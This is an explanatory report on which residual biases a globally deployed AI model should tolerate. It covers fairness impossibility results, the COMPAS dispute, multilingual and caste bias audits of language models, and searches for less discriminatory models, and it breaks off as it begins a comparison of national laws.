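# Choosing which residual biases a globally deployed AI model should tolerate

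## Why a model cannot be fair by every measure at once

A residual bias is a systematic difference in how an AI model treats, serves or portrays groups of people that remains when the developer releases the model. Examples include a speech recogniser that transcribes Glaswegians less accurately than Londoners and an image generator that draws almost every nurse as a woman. Developers know of many such biases at release and tolerate them, meaning they have decided not to reduce them further for now.

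Choosing which biases to tolerate in a model used in many countries is partly a legal and cultural decision, because laws and common ideas of fair treatment differ between countries. The decision also faces a mathematical limit that is the same everywhere. There are several reasonable measures of fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them at once except in a few special cases.

### The measures, in one example

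Suppose an employer (the deployer) screens job applicants with a model built by another company (the developer). Groups A and B each send 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B are suitable for the job. The model selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are suitable, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model is meant to predict, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Precision is the share of selected people who are suitable, which is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the model selects. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) but 5% in group B (40 of 800). The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the model rejects, which is 20% in both groups. The selection ratio is the selection rate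 of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group, in this case 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4.

Many models give a score rather than a yes or no. One fairness measure for these models is calibration, which requires a score to mean the same in every group. If 300 applicants from group A and 90 from group B score 70%, about 210 from group A and 63 from group B should turn out to be suitable.

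Discrimination law restricts distinctions based on protected characteristics, such as sex, race, religion or caste. Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe) means treating people differently because of such a characteristic, as when an employer sets a higher pass mark for women. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination in Europe) arises when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another, as when a minimum height for all applicants excludes more women than men. If the screening model has no information about applicants' group membership, a claim of disparate treatment would be hard to make. But it selects group B at two-fifths the rate of group A, which could serve as initial evidence of disparate impact.

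### The COMPAS dispute

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they cannot all hold at once (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). The problem became widely known only in May 2016, through the American criminal courts.

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that it was biased against Black people. As the companion piece *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction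 that the person would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above "low". Among those who did, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

Northpointe answered with another measure, equal precision. It argued that a high-risk label from COMPAS was about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a white one (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, at 63% and 59%. A separate group of researchers, Flores and colleagues, defended the score as calibrated. Later accounts tend to merge the two replies, and Matsui Smola and Smola attribute the calibration argument to Northpointe. The two measures are similar, but a calibrated score can still have unequal precision at a particular cut-off if one group has more people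 far above it.

So both sides had their figures right, but they were measuring different things in the same data. Students now learn the case this way, for instance in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in the data that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the precision figures but barely changes the error rates, so the reporters' main finding still holds. A more serious concern is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure that depends on them. The hiring example has the same weakness, since somebody had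 to decide who counted as suitable.

In a courtroom, a false positive harms the defendant, who may lose their liberty over a crime they were not going to commit. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant and a false negative harms them, so the same error rate means something different in each case.

### Why the measures pull apart

Chouldechova showed that the gap in COMPAS's error rates was no accident, using an identity that takes a few lines to derive. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the model finds a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives (1 − FNR) × pN right selections. Write PPV for precision (the letters stand for positive predictive value). Each right selection then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at 80% precision, that is one wrong for every four right. Multiply the two to get the number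 of wrong selections, and divide by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome. The result is the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. This is true however the model works. In the hiring example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so the identity gives false positive rates of 1 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 1/4 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Given these base rates, the fourfold gap results from the model having the same precision and false negative rate in both groups.

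Different base rates explain much, but not all, of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The base rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Even if precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

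Moving the threshold does not equalize false positive rates as long as both groups share the same one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, and reports a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate at every shared threshold.

Chouldechova lists three remaining choices: give up equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or equal precision. The original screening model gives up equal false positive rates. The table compares it with the other two options and adds a design with equal selection rates, whose figures rest on the generous assumption that the model finds every suitable person in group B.

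| Design | Selected (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 0.40 |
| Equal error rates | 500, 320 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0.64 |
| Equal precision and false positive rates | 125, 200 | 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 20% | 0.63 (A less selected) |
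| Equal selection rates | 500, 500 | 80%, 40% | 20%, 37.5% | 20%, 0% | 1.00 |

The third row is the only way to equalise those two measures without changing group B's false negatives, even though it looks perverse. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% at 80% precision instead would take 640 correct selections from a group with only 200 suitable people. COMPAS would have had a milder version of this problem. Chouldechova calculated that equalising precision and false positive rates would require missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She prefers, "at least in some cases", to let precision differ, which a deployer can do by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But that means treating people differently by group, which raises a problem under the law on disparate treatment.

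Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

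To apply the proof to the hiring example, let x be the average score of unsuitable applicants and y the average score of suitable ones. The conditions require each average to be the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it, so 500x + 500y = 500 for group A and 800x + 200y = 200 for group B. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every unsuitable applicant therefore scores zero and every suitable one scores 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions, including the useless one where everybody's score is the base rate.

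Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers human judges too, since it assumes nothing about where the scores come from. An employer who replaces the model with a panel of recruiters has the same problem and fewer records of it.

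Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict to equal selection rates. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the following: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They also prove that a score that passes any finite checklist of fairness criteria will still violate some other criterion if the groups' data differ at all, even when base rates are equal. The result is correct, but a developer can give it too much weight, because the violated criterion is a mathematical construction and may not correspond to anything an applicant would complain about.

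### How much room is left

An all-or-nothing theorem gives a developer little help in choosing between a small gap and a large one. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) is more useful because it relates the size of the gaps to the model's error. It assumes a score that is right on average for the whole population, and it takes a weighted sum of two quantities: the score's miscalibration between groups and its imbalance among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this sum equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of those who lack it. If group A makes up 71% of the suitable applicants and 38% of the unsuitable ones, the second factor is 0.33. Adjusting the model cannot change that factor, so the developer can reduce the sum only by reducing the error.

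This makes accuracy more important to fairness than arguments about fairness usually assume. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged moves unfairness from one measure to another, and a fix that reduces accuracy increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, methods that reduced unfairness on one measure tended to increase it on another and to raise the total. However, the total is a net figure, so an imbalance against a group can cancel a miscalibration in its favour, and the total may be small even when both are large. The link to accuracy is also weaker for graded outcomes, such as performance ratings. For these, Elzayn and Goldin construct an artificial example in which an imperfect score is calibrated and balanced even though the group averages differ.

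Base rates can change in response to incentives. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study settings in which people choose their behaviour, such as whether to comply with a rule, knowing how an algorithm will classify them. An institution could first add enough randomness to equalise the error rates, then set rewards or penalties so that both groups behave alike. This would equalise the base rates and therefore precision. In some cases, however, the same decision would have to carry different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine for one of them. Suitability for a job responds to incentives slowly, if at all, so this approach is of little help to a developer choosing what to ship next month.

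### Disparity with a single measure

The results so far concern clashes between measures. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, June 2026) takes a single measure of disparity and examines when a model can be both accurate and equally accurate for everyone. It traces disparity to the task, finite data and the class of models, with a theorem for each. Than measures disparity as the ratio of costs between groups, partly because regulators use ratios. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", for example, sets a benchmark selection ratio of at least 0.8, and the screening model achieves half that.

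The theorem about the task starts from a subgroup on which even the best possible rule makes mistakes. Any rule that serves everyone else no better than this subgroup must then have an average cost at least as high as the subgroup's unavoidable cost. In symbols, for every decision rule h,

a(h) ≥ ε × a_b(h\*) × [1 − p_b × I{ε > 1}]

where a(h) is the average cost over the whole population, a_b(h\*) is the cost that the best rule h\* incurs on subgroup b, and p_b is the subgroup's share of the population. The ratio ε is the cost outside the subgroup divided by the cost inside it, so that ε = 1 means equality. The term I{ε > 1} is 1 when ε exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. The overall cost is the weighted average of the costs inside and outside the subgroup, and no rule can push the inside cost below a_b(h\*).

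If every wrong decision counts equally, the screening model serves group A worse, erring on 200 of its 1,000 applicants compared with 80 of the 1,000 in group B, although group B has the lower selection rate. Suppose the error rate for group A cannot fall below 20% because the application forms lack the information needed to separate the candidates. Equal error rates would then require raising group B's rate from 8% to at least 20%, which would raise the overall rate from 14% to at least 20% without helping anyone in group A. Than describes every rule as "either bad or unfair", but this lower bound does not support so strong a claim. If the minimum were 1%, a rule with equal error rates could be very good, and if both groups were equally hard to judge, equality and accuracy would not conflict.

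Finite data can cause disparity even where a perfect rule exists, but the theorem that shows this is a worst-case result. For any learning method, Than constructs a population on which it does badly. One subgroup always has the same right answer. The rest of the population is divided into at least twice as many small cells as there are training examples, and a coin toss sets the right answer in each cell. The training data leave at least half the cells unseen, and the method can only guess there, so on average it errs on at least a quarter of the people outside the easy subgroup. Than concludes that the expected cost ratio is at least 1/4, which does not rule out equality, a ratio of 1. The construction does show that clean data guarantee nothing without some assumption about the population. But real populations are far more regular than coin tosses, so a developer cannot conclude from this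 theorem that more data would fail to close a particular gap.

The last theorem repeats the first inequality with a different floor, the lowest cost that any model of the chosen type can reach on the subgroup. For example, a screener that ignores foreign qualifications will misjudge people who hold them, however many applications it trains on, but a richer model could do better. Than rightly warns against treating these results as a reason to give up, because more data or a different model can overcome any floor except one that comes from the task itself. Whether comparable limits hold for general-purpose language models needs a separate argument.

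### What the mathematics leaves undecided

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation on how to handle the conflict, and Elzayn and Goldin call their mathematical identity descriptive. Penn and Patty explain that statistics cannot settle the conflict because equal error rates will often favour one group and equal precision another, and the statistics don't measure whose errors matter or how much harm a mistake does. They compare relying on statistics for this choice to asking a statistician whether a false alarm is worse than a missed detection.

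The designs in the hiring table differ in who bears the loss. Under the original model, people in group B are two-fifths as likely to be selected as people in group A. With equal error rates, the employer hires another 120 unsuitable people. With equal precision and false positive rates, it turns away 300 more suitable people from group A, and with equal selection rates, it hires at least 260 more unsuitable people from group B. The employer has to use one of these designs or something in between. The theorems are equally consistent with each, so the choice must rest on the law and on moral argument about who should bear the loss.

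## Listing a model's biases and testing which can still be reduced

The theorems concern biases that no design can avoid. A released model usually also has biases that remain because the developer never looked for them or gave up early on reducing them. Arguing about who should bear a loss makes sense only if someone has to bear it, so the developer first needs to list the model's biases and find out which are unavoidable.

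A screening model does one job, so its list of biases is short. A general-purpose language model may translate a tenancy agreement, summarise a court hearing and rank job applicants, and its developer knows few of these uses in advance. However, the developer does know the main ways such a model can put people at a disadvantage.

### Four kinds of bias

| Kind of bias | Example | Who bears it | How to measure it |
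|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal decisions | A screening model rejects more of the suitable applicants in one group | The people judged, who may never see the model | Compare selection and error rates between groups, or change only the name on a file and see whether the result changes |
| Worse service | A speech recogniser makes more mistakes in one dialect | Users, and anyone whose words it transcribes | Set the same tasks in each language or dialect and compare errors and refusals |
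| Stereotypes | A story generator makes its Jewish characters financiers | Everyone in the group, including people who never use the model | Generate many outputs and count which traits occur together |
| Missing or skewed portrayal | Stories about Indian weddings leave out most castes | The groups left out | Count how often each group appears and compare with a benchmark such as a census |

The two ways of measuring unequal decisions can give different results. Changing the name on a file takes little work and needs no data on outcomes, but it detects only disparate treatment. The original screening model, if it had no information about group membership, would pass this test despite its selection ratio of 0.4. Comparing rates would reveal that gap, but the tester has to know each applicant's group, and some laws restrict collecting that information.

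One kind of bias can also lead to another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses one for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and may affect the judgment. A developer who counted only misheard words would record worse service for these speakers but miss the unequal decisions that can follow.

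Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) point out in *Position* that many audits discard refusals as missing data, although refusal rates differ by the gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation of the group concerned. If a developer trains a model to refuse more often, such an audit will record fewer stereotypes without counting the people who no longer get an answer.

### Why no general certificate of fairness is available

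The limits described so far apply to models that make one kind of prediction. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that large language models (LLMs) cannot be fair in a rigorous sense even by a single measure.

Their argument starts with unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it isn't given the protected characteristic. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but ordinary text has no such column. For example, a sentence might explain that Alice found her trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the sentence no longer makes sense, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Language models can also infer an author's age, location and gender from their writing. This step is sound but proves little, because unawareness is a weak standard, as the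 screening model shows.

The next step is to consider the people who produce content. A search engine can try to give San Francisco's coffee shops a fair share of exposure. But if someone asks a language model how to roast coffee beans, it can answer from what it learned on various websites without sending the reader to any of them. The sites then get equal exposure only because none of them gets any, so a standard based on exposure no longer protects them.

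The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is about the variety of uses. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no useful model can treat groups fairly across every population it might be used on. For instance, suppose the original screening model from the hiring example is used in a country where 20% of applicants in both groups are suitable, and its error rates stay the same. From 1,000 applicants in group A it now selects 160 suitable people and 160 unsuitable ones, so precision for group A falls from 80% to 50%, while for group B it is still 80%. The model hasn't changed, but its precision is no longer equal across the two groups. Uses also differ. A lender may want the model to ignore gender, while a doctor asking about a pregnancy needs it to take gender into account. A developer who removed every sensitive characteristic to suit every use would be left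 with a model that is good for very little.

Finally, a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. For example, a résumé screener and a scorer of video interviews might each pass half of group A and half of group B, with applicants needing to pass both. If the same people in group A pass both, but the two results are independent in group B, then half of group A gets through and only a quarter of group B does.

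Anthis and colleagues propose that developers share information about how people actually use their models and work with those affected, that researchers test fairness in specific uses, and that AI systems help extend these tests to more uses than people could cover by hand. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might get around it. The argument does establish that nobody can certify a language model as fair for all purposes, but it gives developers no reason to think that any given gap in a specific use is unavoidable.

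Raman and colleagues argue that because fairness depends on context, regulators should not hold the provider of a general-purpose model to a fixed result, such as a selection ratio of 0.8. They would require providers to disclose whom they supply and to study how their development choices affect fairness later on. Deployers, who are closer to the users, would do the detailed testing. This division of work realistically reflects what each party knows, but the testing may not get done where a small deployer has neither the skill nor the money for it.

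Vladimirova and colleagues, who cite Anthis, put more of the blame on how researchers test. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four groups when the model continued a story, but in less than 5% for each group when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt would have flagged every group or none, and could have defended either result. "Stereotypes about Muslims" is therefore too vague an entry for the developer's list. The entry also has to state the use, the language and the type of prompt.

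### What outside tests have found

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of stereotypes. The researchers asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt assigned the main character one of 79 traits, which native speakers had translated, and set the story in one of 36 scenes, such as a job interview. This produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in all. Three AI models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits. The researchers kept pairs in which the assigned trait made the recorded trait at least twice as common as it was in general, if the association was statistically significant.

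They found 1,580 such pairs, many of them harmless, such as older characters being retired. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged which ones reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs, and larger or more capable models did no better. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters creative jobs, and 12 tended to put Jewish characters in finance. About half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed many of them.

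These figures count distinct stereotypes, not how often a user would encounter one. They are probably too low for languages other than English, because British raters may not recognise an insult that is obvious in Hindi or Arabic. Most of the authors work for Giskard AI, a company that tests AI models, so they have a commercial interest in finding problems, but they have published their data and code.

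Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia that shapes marriage, work and status. Dalits, once labelled "untouchable", are at the bottom. India's government sorts castes and tribes into several protected categories and calls the remaining, mostly dominant groups the General castes. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states and compared the characters' castes with the census. General castes were over-represented in every state with a plain prompt. The largest excess, 57 percentage points, was in stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh.

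Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In birth stories, asking for another pushed General castes below their share of the population in Rajasthan and Odisha, but they remained far above it in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus remained over-represented in most states whatever the prompt. The researchers suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a model that favours likely words makes a group with a modest majority in its training data appear in nearly all its stories. If they are right, balancing the data will not be enough. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the suggested cause could apply to any model that favours likely words.

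Choosing a census as the benchmark also affects the result. Anthis and colleagues similarly ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions found among chief executives where the user lives. The same pictures can count as skewed or accurate depending on the benchmark. For a model used in many countries, a benchmark based on local proportions has a different value in each.

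*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested how five families of models judge marriage matches. It varied the caste and income in real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site and had the models rate each match on a ten-point scale. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches across castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, and Dalits received an additional penalty. However, the prompts told the models to judge as a bride or groom of a stated caste. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so part of the gap may be an accurate imitation of how families choose. A matchmaking service that used the ratings would still steer people away from Dalits.

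*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in hiring. It tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, keeping qualifications fixed while varying cues such as surnames associated with protected castes. When a model compared two résumés, the order in which it saw them significantly changed which one it preferred. The paper describes earlier Indian research as mixed, with one study reporting that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another finding no significant effect in interview transcripts. Because the test only changes names, it doesn't measure disparate impact, so a model that undervalues rural colleges could pass it and still reject more Dalits.

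*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that hint at a person's group through cultural cues without naming it. A score of zero means no lean towards the stereotype. When the text did not contain the answer and the model should have said so, open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, higher than for any other characteristic, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, caste scores were only 0.03 to 0.14. Together with the earlier findings, this suggests that caste bias is strongest when a model has to invent a character or guess at a fact, and weakest when a detailed résumé leaves little to guess. This is an inference from separate experiments, but a developer could easily check it by repeating the hiring test with very short résumés.

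A model's average score can hide rare but severe failures. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, therefore scored 11 models on 901 sensitive prompts and looked at the worst 5% of results. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in these worst cases. Their table gives little support for this, because ranking the models by worst cases instead of by average only makes two adjacent models swap places. Three AI models did the scoring, and two of them were among the models tested. Looking at the worst cases is still a sensible precaution, but this study does not show that it would change many decisions.

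### What a test designed in the United States misses

Many developers report results on BBQ, an American test of stereotypes in question answering. Each question describes two people and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong, sometimes without giving enough information to tell. Leading models score almost perfectly, and Le Jeune and colleagues cite 99.7% for Claude Opus. Yet every model in their own test, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, produced harmful stereotypes when writing stories. Avoiding stereotypes in a story is a different skill from recognising them in a quiz, and users ask for stories more often than quizzes.

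An American bias test also uses American categories. BBQ covers race, religion and gender but has no questions on caste, so a model with a perfect score could still have a strong caste bias. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), ChatGPT-5 often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit".

Translating the test does not solve the problem, because stereotypes differ between languages. In *StereoTales*, models prompted in English linked Latin American immigrants with a lack of education, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. The same word can also bring different people to mind. In several languages of mainly Christian countries, the models produced more harmful associations about Christians, which seems odd because Christians are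 the majority there. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English the label "Christian" brings to mind a working-class Latin American immigrant, so the prejudice is about class and origin.

Grammar also limits which stereotypes can be tested by swapping one group for another. SHADES, a multilingual test from 2025, contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages and people's judgments of where each one is current. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes an attempt to reuse it by swapping groups within a sentence. This fails for "Working women can't be good mothers", because changing "women" to "men" would also require changing "mothers" to "fathers". Removing such cases, and sentences with an unsuitable word order, left 194 usable stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese.

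Another approach is to start with what people write locally. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) presents a test of 12,000 items drawn from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. The researchers translated only their search terms, and used a format with two blanks so that the gender of a French or Spanish word would not reveal the answer. Unlike translated items, these don't match across languages, so if a model does worse in German than in French, the cause may be the language, the country or the posts. Using local text avoids translation problems but doesn't guarantee balance, since Reddit users don't represent any country's population well.

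AI judges can reintroduce the same blind spots. In *StereoTales*, the models' harm ratings broadly agreed with the human panel's (correlation 0.62), but the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about religion, immigration status, education and income. They slightly overrated the harm of stereotypes about gender, which developers have worked on longest. This weakens the case for Anthis and colleagues' third remedy, at least for now. Developers can use AI to generate tests in many languages, but people with local knowledge should do some of the judging.

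### Separating avoidable biases from forced ones

Before searching for a better model, a developer should check that the present one predicts the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one that did not. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still send help to the wrong people. No trade-off forced the designers to accept this bias, because predicting health instead of cost would reduce it and serve the programme's purpose better.

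Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always measured against a chosen variable, such as an applicant's similarity to current employees, which may be a poor stand-in for what the employer wants to know. He concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. He is right, but choosing a better variable does not remove the conflict between fairness measures, which arises for any variable whose base rates differ between groups.

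A better target can reduce the conflict. Suppose that managers assigned the "suitable" label in the hiring example and wrongly labelled 100 suitable people in group B as unsuitable. The group's true base rate would then be 30%, not 20%. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate in group A would have to be about 2.3 times that in group B, rather than four times.

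Once the target is right, the developer can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another workable method that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. There are often many models with nearly the same accuracy and different gaps, because training involves arbitrary choices, so a search has a fair chance of success. Suppose the developer is rebuilding the screening model for a market where applications contain less information about group B. The groups are as before, with 500 suitable applicants in group A and 200 in group B. The search produces three models, all of which select 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable people from group A. They differ in group B:

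| Model | Selected from B (right, wrong) | Accuracy | Selection ratio | False negative rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120, 30 | 84.5% | 0.30 | 20%, 40% | 80%, 80% |
| Y | 140, 40 | 85% | 0.36 | 20%, 30% | 80%, 78% |
| Z | 160, 90 | 83.5% | 0.50 | 20%, 20% | 80%, 64% |

If the goals are accuracy and a higher selection ratio, Y is better than X on both. In group B, it selects 20 more suitable people and 10 more unsuitable ones. X's only advantage is that its precision is exactly equal across groups, and Y comes within about two points of that, so a developer who released X would be tolerating a bias for little benefit.

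Compared with Y, Z selects another 20 suitable people in group B and closes the gap in false negative rates, but it also selects another 50 unsuitable people, and its accuracy is 1.5 points lower. Y and Z form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. X is not on the frontier, and its distance from Y measures how much of its bias is avoidable.

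A frontier depends on how thoroughly the developer has searched for better models. If the developer later matched the original screening model, which selected 160 suitable and 40 unsuitable people from group B, accuracy would rise to 86% and the selection ratio to 0.40, and Y would drop off the frontier too. A bias that looks unavoidable may therefore be unavoidable only with the current data, budget or type of model.

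The same comparison works for stereotypes and portrayal, with different goals on the axes. When Le Jeune and colleagues added an instruction that forbade stereotypes, models tended to produce fewer harmful associations. An instruction to make characters diverse and inclusive made little difference. If forbidding stereotypes does not make the stories worse or refusals more frequent, the bias it removes was avoidable. The prompts Seth and colleagues tried are a harder case, because in some states they replaced one skew with another.

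### Finding the frontier from outside

An outsider who suspects that a company's model is like X will have difficulty proving it. In American disparate impact cases, the claimant generally has to prove that a better alternative exists, and the obvious way to do that is to build one. Building a large model takes more money, data and expertise than most claimants have, and the company may refuse access to its own model and data on the grounds that they are trade secrets. Tracing the frontier in the usual way is even more expensive, because it means training many models as large as the disputed one.

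*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper method based on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a large model will perform from the results of small ones. The auditor trains as few as seven small models, records the prediction error and the gap in selection rates for each, and fits the formula to these points. The auditor then uses the formula to estimate the frontier for models the size of the disputed one. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data it learned from, but the company does not have to hand over the model itself.

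The formula sets an upper bound on the error at the frontier. If the disputed model's error exceeds the bound at the same gap, a better model should exist. If its error is lower, the test is inconclusive, so the company cannot claim to have been cleared.

The formula's main weakness is its limited evidence. Cen and colleagues derived it from assumptions about how the data arise and tested it only on synthetic data. It still worked when they broke some of those assumptions, which is encouraging, but real applications are messier. The method also measures fairness only as equal selection rates, so an auditor worried about false negatives would need a new formula.

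### Whether a small slack removes the conflict

The theorems in their simplest form demand exact equality, which few employers or regulators would insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what happens if the measures may differ by a few points. For the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy, they derived a formula. Let γ be the permitted difference in each measure and d the difference in base rates. Out of all possible pairs of error rates for the first group, the share that can satisfy all three conditions is

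4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

as long as γ is no more than half of d. With a slack of five points and the base rates in the hiring example, which are 30 points apart, the share is 56%. That sounds generous, but the count includes models no better than a coin toss. Accuracy is also easier to equalise than precision. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, accuracy can differ only because the groups contain different proportions of suitable people, and this matters little when the two error rates are close to each other.

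When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with precision, they found no simple formula and had a computer count the solutions. A slack of five points often removed the conflict when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. Solutions were more common when the base rates were near 50% and the model was precise. They were also more common when an employer had few places, because it could take only the applicants the model was surest of. Combining characteristics, such as race and sex, made solutions rarer, since base rates tend to differ more between smaller groups.

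They then tried five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and characteristic, at least one list of people met all three conditions. One failure was the Ukrainian exam in German, where urban and rural base rates differed by 18 points and both were low. In an American survey, base rates for travel times differed by 21 points between racial groups but were nearer 50%, and solutions existed for lists containing between 5% and 55% of the people.

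This contradicts the remark by Anthis and colleagues that several fairness measures cannot hold together in practice "even to an approximation", but not the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues on approximate fairness. That theorem concerns how the gaps behave as they become very small, and an allowance of five points is large by comparison. However, the computer chose its lists using the true outcomes, which a real model has to predict. Bell and colleagues showed that fair selections usually exist, but they say that how to find a model that makes them is an open question.

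In the hiring example, a slack of five points is not enough. X, Y and Z all have a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 80% in group A. To come within five points of both figures in group B, a model would have to select at least 120 of the 800 unsuitable people (15%). At least 75% of the people it selected would also have to be suitable, so it would need at least 360 suitable people, but group B has only 200.

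A more accurate model could keep the two groups within five points of each other on all three measures. Suppose it selected 400 suitable and 40 unsuitable people from group A, and 165 suitable and 25 unsuitable people from group B. Precision would be 91% for group A and 87% for group B, the false positive rates 8% and 3%, and the false negative rates 20% and 17.5%. Overall accuracy would be 90%, compared with 85% for Y, so the developer would have to cut mistakes by a third to remove the conflict in this market.

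## Comparing what different countries' laws forbid and excuse

The search for alternatives left the hiring developer with model Y, which is more accurate, and model Z, which selects group B at a higher rate. Before weighing accuracy against the gap in selection rates, the developer needs to know whether the law already determines the choice. It partly does in the United States and the European Union. In India, much depends on whether the employer is a government office or a private firm.

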